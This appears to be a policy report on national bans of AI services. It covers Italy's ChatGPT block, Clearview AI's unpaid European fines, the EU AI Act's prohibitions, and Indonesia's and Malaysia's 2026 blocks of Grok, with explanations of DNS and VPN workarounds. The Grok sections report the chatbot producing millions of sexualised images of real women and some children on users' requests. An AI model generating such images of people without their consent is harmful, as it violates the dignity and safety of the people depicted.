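Investors seem to have expected much larger losses than the GitHub data show. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the shares of Italian firms with greater exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse during the block than those of less exposed firms. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the study also compared Italian firms with matched firms elsewhere in Europe. This helps to separate the effect of the block from a general fall in technology shares. Bertomeu and colleagues found that smaller firms lost more. Bertomeu, quoted in WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), argued that cheap AI tools help small businesses compete with large ones without heavy investment.

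The 9% is a gap between two groups of firms, not the share of their value that Italian companies lost. The gap would be 9% if exposed firms fell by 9% and the others did not change, but also if exposed firms fell by 4% and the others rose by 5%.

The fall in market value is also too large to be explained by four weeks without a chatbot. If a firm earns 6% of its market value in a year, losing all its profit for four weeks would cost it about 0.5% of that value. Investors may have feared a much longer block or stricter rules on AI in general, and the result is better evidence of those fears than of the firms' actual losses. Something else may also have hurt the exposed firms that month.

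### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

Italy's block was too short to show how evasion develops over time. China, Russia and Iran provide a longer test because OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT there, and China itself also restricts access. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for traces of ChatGPT in preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before journal publication.

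The researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart. The polished versions used words such as "delve" unusually often. The researchers then ran the program on new preprints and compared countries with and without legal access to ChatGPT.

In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, use did not differ significantly between countries with and without access. By August 2023, the program flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries where ChatGPT was available. This gap appeared before China's first major domestic chatbot opened to the general public at the end of that month. Over the whole period to March 2024, use was higher in countries without legal access, by about 8 percentage points in biology and medicine and by 2 points in a sample from computing, physics and other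 fields.

Scientists who do not write in English at work have more reason to use ChatGPT, which could explain why use was higher in China. Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison among Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still about 2 points higher in the countries without access. This makes language less likely to explain the whole gap, but it does not show that bans encourage use. China and South Korea differ in many ways besides access to ChatGPT, and no one observed Chinese scientists before and after a ban, as researchers could with developers in Italy.

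The study also measures how many papers show signs of ChatGPT, not how often scientists used it. A scientist who borrows a colleague's account once to polish an abstract counts as much as one who uses ChatGPT all day. A ban could prevent much everyday use without affecting the figures. Scientists have an unusually strong motive to evade a ban, since publishing in English matters to their careers. They could buy accounts, foreign phone numbers or access through another person's server.

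### How far the 2023 results still apply

These results are dated because they cover ChatGPT's first sixteen months, when it often wrote faulty code and most firms had barely begun to use it. More recent publications have not updated them. *Beyond Code* appeared in 2025 but studies the same Italian block, and the study of preprints was published in a journal in April 2025 but uses data that end in March 2024. In July 2024 OpenAI took further steps against software developers connecting from countries it does not serve, so the results for China describe a looser barrier than the later one.

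The harm from a block today would depend on how many models it covered. An Italian firm that lost only ChatGPT could switch to a rival or run an open-weight model on its own computers, so it might lose little. The 2023 figures probably far understate what firms would lose from a block on all leading models, because firms now rely on them for much more of their work. People would also have a stronger motive to evade such a block, since a developer without a VPN might lose the tool that writes most of her code, rather than the unreliable helper she would have lost in 2023.

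### A temporary block as leverage

The block did little to undo the harms that had prompted it. It stopped Italians who did not bypass it from sending OpenAI new text, but it could not recover the data exposed in March or remove Italians' data from a trained model. Even with the block in place, ChatGPT could give a user in France false information about a person in Rome, whether or not that person had ever used it.

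The conditions for OpenAI's return helped her more, because they gave non-users a way to object to the use of their data and to have false statements corrected or erased. These conditions required a foreign company to change its behavior, so the block worked like a trade measure.

Such pressure works only on a supplier that wants to return. OpenAI began negotiating within days, whereas DeepSeek told the same regulator in 2025 that European law did not apply to it. OpenAI may also have feared that other countries would block ChatGPT too. European regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT after the Italian order, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. A small country with no prospect of others joining it would probably have obtained less.

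The Garante had less leverage once the service was back. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because, it said, the company had not run the publicity campaign due in May 2023. It also accused OpenAI of failing to report the data breach, having no proper legal basis for training, informing users poorly and lacking a system to verify their ages.

A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether any of these accusations were true. Under EU data law, a company with a base in one member state answers mainly to that state's regulator for conduct that affects several countries. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, while the Italian case was under way. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The court disagreed and held that the whole case should have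 gone to Ireland (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the accusations.

The judgment leaves room for another emergency block, since the court noted that EU law still lets a national regulator take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. But if the company has a base in another EU country, the regulator can no longer count on imposing a fine afterwards. It therefore has good reason to make its most important demands a condition of lifting the block. If it demands too much, the block will last longer. People who obey it will then lose more by going without the service, and more of the others will find a way around it.

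## Clearview AI and the limits of banning facial recognition

Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, has ignored most of the European orders against it. The company says it has no customers in the European Union, so a regulator there has no service to suspend. Italy, by contrast, could put pressure on OpenAI because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back.

Facial recognition can harm a country's residents in two ways. Someone in the country may use it on them, as when a police officer identifies a protester or a shop turns away a customer. A government can forbid that. A foreign company may also copy photos of residents' faces into its database, and refusing to buy or use its product does not prevent this.

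### From a web photo to a match

Clearview uses programs called crawlers to visit public web pages automatically and copy any image that contains a face, a practice known as scraping. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* lists social networks, news sites and public registers among the sources, and puts the database at more than 60 billion images in May 2025.

Software then converts each face into a template, a list of numbers that describes it, and stores the template with a link to the page where the picture appeared. To identify someone, a client uploads a photograph. The system makes a template from it and looks for similar stored templates. The client receives a report with the most similar images and related data, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the official summary of a British ruling.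 The linked pages often give the person's name.

Two faces are "close" if the distance between their templates is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a template has only three values and the uploaded face gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.5). A stored picture of the same woman gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) and a picture of a stranger gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). The straight-line distance from the uploaded face is about 0.14 for the first picture and 0.94 for the second. If the system counts anything under 0.4 as a match, it returns only the first. Real templates have many more values, and the distance between two people who look alike can fall under the limit. In a database of 60 billion images, a system that wrongly matched one in a billion comparisons would still return 60 pictures of the wrong people.

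The template also changes how the law treats a photograph. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Vlačihová explains that an ordinary photograph becomes biometric data under the GDPR only once software extracts a template from it. A company may then process that data only under a narrow exception, such as the person's explicit consent, which Clearview did not ask for.

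A person can't reliably stay out of Clearview's database by avoiding social media, because a friend may post a picture of her. Clearview still has its copy if the friend later deletes the picture.

### European fines and orders

European regulators have repeatedly found that Clearview broke the law.

| Regulator | Fine | What it ordered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 2021 | None | Erasure of a complainant's face data | Clearview said it had deleted some data |
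| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Deletion and an end to collection | No reply through the New York consulate |
| Britain, May 2022 | £7.5 million | Deletion and an end to collection | Clearview appealed |
| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | Deletion and an end to collection | The consulate could not deliver the notice |
| France, October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in April 2023 | Deletion and an end to unlawful collection | No proof of compliance within the two-month limit |
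| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | An end to the violations, with up to €5.1 million in further penalties | Clearview denied that EU law applied |

The EU fines, including the extra French penalty, total €95.7 million. In April 2025, Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia, reported that Clearview had paid nothing and apparently had not deleted Europeans' data. That October, the Austrian privacy group noyb still described the fines as unpaid, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

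Outsiders can't inspect the database, so the evidence on deletion is weaker than the evidence on payment. *Facial recognition* (2023), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, reports that the French regulator concluded Clearview had disobeyed because the company sent no proof of compliance. A Solomon reporter asked Clearview what data it held on a colleague and got no answer. The Dutch regulator found that the company also failed to answer two such requests from residents, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

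### Why the regulators cannot collect

Greece's tax authority would normally collect the Greek fine, but Clearview has no business or known assets in the country. No treaty obliges American courts to enforce such a fine. Greek officials told Solomon that they had chosen the maximum amount to "name and shame" the company and did not expect payment.

Clearview's lack of a European office also affects which regulators may act against it. Ireland's regulator took the lead in OpenAI's case because OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary. Clearview has no European base, so every national regulator may fine it, but only on behalf of people in its own country, as heise online's *Clearview* explains. Clearview therefore faces more regulators than OpenAI does, but none of them can make it pay its fines.

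Clearview also argues that it can't comply. Ton-That, its founder and former chief executive, said that a public photograph doesn't show whether someone is French, so the company cannot delete French residents' data. This is only partly convincing. A French web address or a location stored with an image would identify many likely candidates, though it would miss others and include some foreigners. If the company could not tell which faces were French, it would have to delete far more than those to comply, so an enforceable order from one country would protect people in many others.

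Regulators have looked for other ways to put pressure on Clearview. The Dutch authority warned that Dutch organisations would break the law by using Clearview, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*. That warning can keep the system out of Dutch police stations and shops, but it has little effect on Clearview if the company has no Dutch customers. The authority also began examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. France's regulator reportedly approached the US Federal Trade Commission, which is not obliged to help.

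In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Some privacy violations are crimes under Austrian law, which would allow prosecutors to pursue individuals and use EU-wide criminal procedures. A conviction could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe, but it would not by itself remove Austrians' facial data from servers in the United States.

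### Britain's dispute over jurisdiction

Britain is the one European country where Clearview has fought its fine in court. In October 2023 a first tribunal sided with the company, ruling that the GDPR did not apply because Clearview served only law enforcement and national security agencies outside Britain and the EU, and their contractors (DLA Piper, *ICO v Clearview*, 2025).

The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. The case depended on two limits to the law, one of which excludes activities outside EU law, such as national security. The judges held that this exclusion protects activities that states have reserved for themselves, and that a private company is not covered merely because it works for foreign police forces.

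The other limit concerns companies based abroad. The GDPR covers them if, among other things, their use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory. Clearview says it doesn't monitor anyone. The judges held that monitoring can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for possible later use, even if nobody is watching. They added that the law covers a company whose work relates to monitoring by its clients. On this reading, Clearview falls under the law when it builds the database, not only when an officer searches it.

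The ruling gave the regulator jurisdiction but did not uphold the fine. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. In December 2025 Clearview received permission to appeal, according to a statement by the ICO, the British regulator, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three questions for the judges: whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator, argues that Clearview must lose if it monitors behaviour itself. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*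 (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview told the court a deletion order could end its business.

Even after a final victory, the regulator would face the same problem as Greece, because a British court can declare that a fine is due but cannot seize money in New York. A victory would, however, weaken the argument that working for foreign police puts a company beyond British privacy law. That could matter more to companies with British offices or customers.

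American courts have more direct power over Clearview. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data, by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies across the United States. A separate class settlement would have given people in the database a claim on the company's future value instead of immediate cash. A federal appeals court threw out that class settlement in July 2026 (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*). According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the judges objected that nobody had properly represented the nationwide group in approving a deal with "meager" benefits. Even in Clearview's home country, people whose faces it copied have struggled to get compensation.

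### What happened when police were forbidden to use it

Governments have more power over their own police than over Clearview, but they often discover violations late. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 after officers had used Clearview without authorisation. Unlike Clearview, the police could not dispute that Swedish law applied to them. But the fine could not undo the searches or recover the photographs officers had already uploaded.

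In an ordinary police search that did not involve Clearview, Austrian police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces, which led to a criminal investigation of an innocent person. The country's privacy regulator ruled the search unlawful, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* by epicenter.works, which brought the complaint. The victim had a remedy in Austria, but only after the investigation.

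Police can also evade a local ban by asking another force to run facial recognition searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had made such requests, although both cities restricted the technology. The known requests were few, but police records may not show every informal one. A national law can prevent this more easily because it can bind both the force that asks and the force that searches. A ban on using the results would also cover searches run abroad.

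### The EU's list of prohibited practices

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risks, includes such national and EU-wide bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices. Eight bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on tools that create sexual images without consent, applies from 2 December 2026. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's first proposal did not cover scraped face databases or emotion recognition, and lawmakers added both during negotiations.

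Most of the bans have limits or exceptions:

| Prohibited practice | What the ban leaves out |
|---|---|
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Scoring for a specific lawful purpose, such as creditworthiness |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Targeted searches for certain victims, serious and imminent threats, and suspects in serious crimes |
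| Predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone | Support for a human assessment that rests on objective facts |
| Sorting people by biometrics to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data |
| Untargeted scraping to build face databases | Targeted collection of particular people's images |

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, gives examples of banned uses in *Prohibited practices*. A call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track whether its staff are angry, and a school may not use AI to monitor pupils' attention. The ban concerns only workers and students, so it does not stop the call centre from analysing its customers' voices. It also applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it does not cover software that guesses an employee's mood from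 the wording of her emails.

Police can use the exception only if their country has passed a law permitting live identification, and they normally need approval from a court or independent authority for each use. In an urgent case they may start without approval and request it within 24 hours. The AI Act's ban applies only to live identification. Police who search recorded footage after a protest face other requirements but no outright prohibition, so the ban would not have prevented the Austrian investigation. The older privacy rules gave more protection in that case than the ban did.

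The EU amended the act in 2026. The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the member states gave final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The changes kept the original bans but delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready, according to an updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

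### Foreign systems and the place where their output is used

The AI Act also covers providers and users outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Suppose a recruitment firm in Singapore uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Lyon. The act applies to the firm because the employer uses the ranking in France, even if the firm's computers and staff are all in Singapore.

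It is unclear whether the rule covers a foreign company that didn't intend its output to be used in the EU. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) points out that one of the act's introductory clauses refers to output that a foreign company *intends* people to use in the EU, whereas the binding article refers only to output used there. If the Singapore firm made its ranking for a client in Tokyo, and the client sent it to a French subsidiary without telling the firm, the act could apply to the firm under the article's wording but not under the introductory clause's.

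Neither wording clearly covers Clearview's main business. When a police officer in Texas searches for a Spanish tourist's face, the officer uses the output in Texas. The scraping ban would cover a company that sold such a system in the EU or used one there, but Clearview says it does neither. The GDPR may apply to Clearview because its scope depends partly on where the people in the data are, while this part of the AI Act depends on where someone uses the output. The GDPR is therefore better suited to the copying of Europeans' faces, although regulators still have difficulty enforcing it.

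As with Italy's block on ChatGPT, both laws work better against foreign companies that want European business. French inspectors can inspect the Singapore recruiter's clients in Lyon, and the AI Act allows fines on large companies of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices.

### What one person can refuse

A person can avoid most of the harm a companion chatbot might do to her by not using it. She gives up the company or entertainment it offers, and a friend might still tell the chatbot about her, but nobody normally requires her to talk to it. An employer's screening software is harder to refuse, because an applicant who refuses may lose the chance of a job. She may not know the employer uses it.

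The GDPR gives her some protection. She has a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects, which can include rejection for a job. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law allows them or if she gives explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or her consent, she can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human review it. She can also ask what data the company holds about her.

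An employer could try to avoid these duties by having a recruiter approve the software's ranking without examining it. Courts have limited this tactic. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a German credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a recruiter who nearly always follows a ranking. Also in 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that humans had played little more than a symbolic role in Uber's dismissal of several drivers. A lower court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give drivers the information they were owed. The drivers won with a campaign group's help after years of litigation, which few rejected applicants could afford.

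Evidence from New York City suggests that many job applicants don't receive the information they would need to object. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to notify applicants and publish a bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such tools and the law lets employers judge whether theirs count, but an applicant could not tell why a notice was missing. The EU's high-risk rules will require employers to tell applicants when such a system helps to decide about them, but the 2026 delay postponed this requirement until December 2027. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, so existing rights may change as well.

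People have even less chance to refuse a stranger's camera. Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, warns in *Smart glasses* that the devices can record people without their consent, and that future models may identify a passer-by when the wearer looks at her. In a French survey of 2,128 adults in January 2026, 67% considered the glasses a privacy risk, according to CNIL's *Smart glasses*. The survey did not measure how often wearers record people.

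In *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns*, noyb says that a person recorded by smart glasses may have a right to object, but would have to know who was wearing them. EU privacy law also exempts purely personal or household use, which may cover some of what a wearer films. Brandstätter and Howse (2026) report in *EU privacy regulators eye common approach to risks of AI-enabled smart glasses* that European regulators have begun work on common safeguards for people the glasses record.

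Some institutions have not waited for a general rule. Exam rooms and courtrooms have restricted the glasses, according to the G7 DPAs (2026), the privacy regulators of seven large economies. Staff can enforce such a rule at the door, but a pedestrian cannot enforce one on the street. A government could also ban the sale of glasses that identify strangers. Camera glasses without that feature would still take photographs, and if a wearer posted one online, a foreign crawler could copy the faces in it.

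## Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok over sexual deepfakes

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. A woman could be a victim without ever using Grok, just as a person can be in Clearview's database without knowing of the company.

Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. A user can tag the account under a photo and ask for a change, and Grok posts the altered picture in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that making and spreading a sexual deepfake used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photo, generating the picture in private and posting it somewhere else. On X, a single public request could do all of this.

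### From the first complaints to the blocks

Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards. According to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026), X's replies relied mainly on users to report bad images. Users can report an image only after Grok has made it, and the regulator considered X's approach inadequate because it did not address the tool's design.

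On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications ministry had already found that the chatbot lacked adequate safeguards against making pornography from people's photos, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*. The ministry also summoned X that day to explain how it would prevent further misuse. It relied on a 2020 regulation that lets the government restrict platforms that fail to moderate "prohibited content", ANTARA (2026) reported. Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January and said the block would last until X had effective safeguards, especially for women and children. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute.

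Indonesia and Malaysia ended their blocks after receiving assurances from X. Malaysian officials met the company on 21 January (Wong, 2026, *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*) and restored access two days later, after X confirmed that it had introduced the required measures. Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February. ANTARA reported that X had promised in writing to strengthen its safeguards, restrict some features and respond to incidents, and that the ministry had warned it would block Grok again if X broke these promises. Neither government's announcement cited a test of the new safeguards.

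The blocks worked partly as trade measures, like Italy's block on ChatGPT, but their effect is hard to judge. X had limited image-making to paying users on 8 January, before either block. It tightened the rules again in mid-January, when Britain, India and the United States were also investigating.

### How many images Grok made

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

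The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, used a smaller sample and a broader definition. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images, or 65%, as sexualised. At that rate, about 3 million of the total 4.6 million images over 11 days would be sexualised. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total.

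The 65% has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The margin for the estimate of children is about a fifth, because that estimate is based on only 101 pictures. The group's definition affects the 3 million more than sampling error does. The group counted men as well as women, and included people in swimwear. It did not examine the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its total may therefore include men and women who asked for pictures of themselves in swimwear.

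A separate sample supports the lower estimate. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. This implies that roughly 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the Times's 41%, although the two categories are not identical.

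### How a network block works

When someone opens grok.com, their phone first looks up the site's numerical address in a directory called the domain name system (DNS). Most people use the directory that their internet provider runs, and a government can order providers to return a false result. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes two kinds: a reply that the name does not exist, and the address of a page announcing the block. Either way, the phone does not reach Grok, although Grok's servers are still running.

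A user can get Grok's correct numerical address by choosing another directory in her phone's settings, which takes about a minute. A provider can go further and discard all traffic to that address. Changing the directory won't get around that, but a VPN will, because the provider then sees only a connection to the VPN's server. Blocking an address can also cut off unrelated websites that share it.

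Some Malaysians may have been able to reach Grok without either workaround. Their government blocked Grok but left the rest of X open, the communications minister told Bernama (2026), and a request to Grok's account is an ordinary post on X. Because the connection is encrypted, an internet provider can tell that a customer is using X but not that she is writing to Grok, so X itself would have to switch Grok off for Malaysian users.

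Reports differ on whether Grok stopped answering in Malaysia. The Edition's *Malaysia suspends access to Musk's Grok AI* says an AFP reporter in Kuala Lumpur got no response on the first day, but the Guardian reported that Grok was still answering Malaysian accounts. Both reports could be right if the testers reached Grok in different ways or at different times.

### The objection that a block is censorship

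Musk accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship, and a block is more open to that charge. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok in February and March 2026. They confirmed that Grok had made a sexualised picture on request in 1,526 of them, fewer than one in a thousand. The share was probably higher in early January, but people also used Grok to look up facts and argue about politics, and a block stops those uses too. The legal grounds were also broad, and a government could use the same powers against its critics. Indonesia's regulation covers "prohibited content" in general, and Malaysia objected to indecent and grossly offensive images as well as to those made without consent.

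Supporters of the blocks can reply that a woman cannot answer a fake nude of herself with a better argument, as she could an opinion. Ang (2026) in Fortune quotes an expert who argued that if safeguards are not credible, access to the tool becomes "a legitimate policy question". This justifies the temporary blocks with stated conditions that both countries imposed, but not a long block of the whole chatbot if the company is willing to switch off only the image editing. Governments depend on the company for that option because they cannot turn off a single feature themselves.

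### A victim in Jakarta and a user abroad

Suppose a woman in Jakarta posts a holiday photo. A former classmate who now lives in Melbourne copies it, asks Grok to undress her and sends the result to her colleagues. Indonesia's block does not affect any of these steps, because the classmate reaches Grok through an Australian internet provider and the picture enters Indonesia as an ordinary message. If he still lived in Jakarta, the block might have stopped him, or at least forced him to find another tool.

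Blocking Grok for users in Indonesia therefore removes only part of the harm, and nobody has measured how much. It may remove a large part of the harm to private individuals. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that such images increasingly target people from the maker's own surroundings, such as a school or workplace. Actresses and politicians are more exposed to strangers abroad. Blocking X as well would not stop images from arriving by private message, and would make it harder for victims to find and report copies on X.

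In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the Parliament's women. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages that combined a biography or portrait with a link to an undressing tool. Politicians cannot avoid this by refusing to use AI, and they can hardly keep their pictures off the internet.

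Other responses act at different points between the person who asks for a picture and the person it shows:

| Response | What it acts on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A national block | Users in the country | The classmate in Melbourne |
| X's limits by location | Users, according to where they appear to be | Users in countries where such pictures are legal |
| British and EU investigations of X | The platform | Pictures that people make and send privately |
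| The EU ban on undressing tools | The maker, and those who use the tool | Foreign sites that ignore the ban |
| Rules on removal within 48 hours | The image | Copies that people have saved |
| Jess Asato's suit for a court order | The defendants, and through them the image | People outside the case |

### X's own restrictions and later tests

In mid-January X said that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing for any user. It also announced location-based limits for places where such pictures are illegal. A website can usually infer a user's country from their IP address, because each internet provider has its own range of addresses, but users can get around this with a VPN.

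Limits by location also depend on where the user is rather than where the victim is. The classmate in Melbourne is subject to the rule for Australia, whatever the law is in Jakarta. X could not easily apply the victim's law instead, since a photograph does not show where she lives. Only a limit that applies everywhere protects her from every user.

After X limited Grok worldwide, Conger and colleagues found that it largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limit did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could continue to make sexual images in private.

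Fontana and colleagues studied public use of Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They used an AI model to screen 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. The model flagged 2,643, and a person then checked each one. The 1,526 confirmed cases were 3.05% of the conversations screened. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person pictured, and excluding these lowers the figure to 2.94%.

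That is far below the 41% and 65% estimated for early January, which suggests that the restrictions helped. The size of the fall is uncertain because Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where the user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture. They also could not see what people did in Grok's private app. Their figure covers all of X, so it does not show whether the location-based limits worked.

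Nine users accounted for about a fifth of the remaining confirmed cases, so X could have prevented many of them by suspending a few accounts, at least until the users opened new ones. Other cases are harder to prevent because many users sexualised a picture through a series of small changes, such as a shorter hem or thinner fabric. A filter that judges each request separately may allow every one of them.

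### Investigations of X as a platform

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The act treats an AI-made picture posted on X like any other post. According to the law firm Katten, the act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites and it cannot generate pornography. Ofcom is therefore investigating what X allows on its network, not how xAI built Grok.

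Ofcom planned its own audit for February and March, using accounts and devices that its researchers controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. In a 14 October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It set aside the duties to protect children after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even provisional findings, whereas Indonesia had blocked Grok within days of the first complaints.

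Ofcom has stronger powers than a simple block. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a platform, or internet providers to block it. Losing payments or advertising would cost a foreign company money even if its British users got around a block with VPNs.

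A platform can also comply with British law by hiding a picture only from people in Britain. The release reproduced in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* says this in response to concerns about what users elsewhere may see. Hiding the picture this way spares other countries from British rules, but a British victim's relatives in Canada could still see it.

The European Commission opened its own case against X in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Fontana and colleagues report that the Commission cited the risk of manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material from Grok's integration into X. This case also targets the platform, but because xAI owns X and makes Grok, pressure on X can also lead to changes in Grok. That would be harder if X and Grok belonged to different companies.

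### The EU ban on undressing tools

The EU's ban on undressing tools, often called "nudifiers", applies directly to their makers. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has forbidden anyone to market, put into service or use these tools in the EU. The wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

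The ban can cover a general chatbot even if it was not designed to make such images. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the ban also applies to a provider when these images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of its system. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that when lawmakers agreed on the measure in May, they described this part as a ban on marketing systems without reasonable safety measures. Many of Grok's January pictures might still have been outside the ban, because a woman in a bikini is not necessarily showing intimate parts.

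Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten largest undressing sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. The one that had apparently closed was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, but regulators had the same difficulty enforcing rules against Clearview, which had no European office they could act against.

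The sites drew over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. If an EU block stopped every visit from the EU, about five-sixths of the traffic would remain, and the remaining visitors could still upload photographs of Europeans. Closing the sites would protect people in the EU much better than blocking access from the EU.

Regulators can also press the companies that undressing sites depend on. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of undressing tools. Shultz and colleagues want to extend legal duties to payment providers, web hosts and the firms that register site names. A site can operate without a European office, but it needs a host, and it loses customers if they cannot pay.

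### Removing the images

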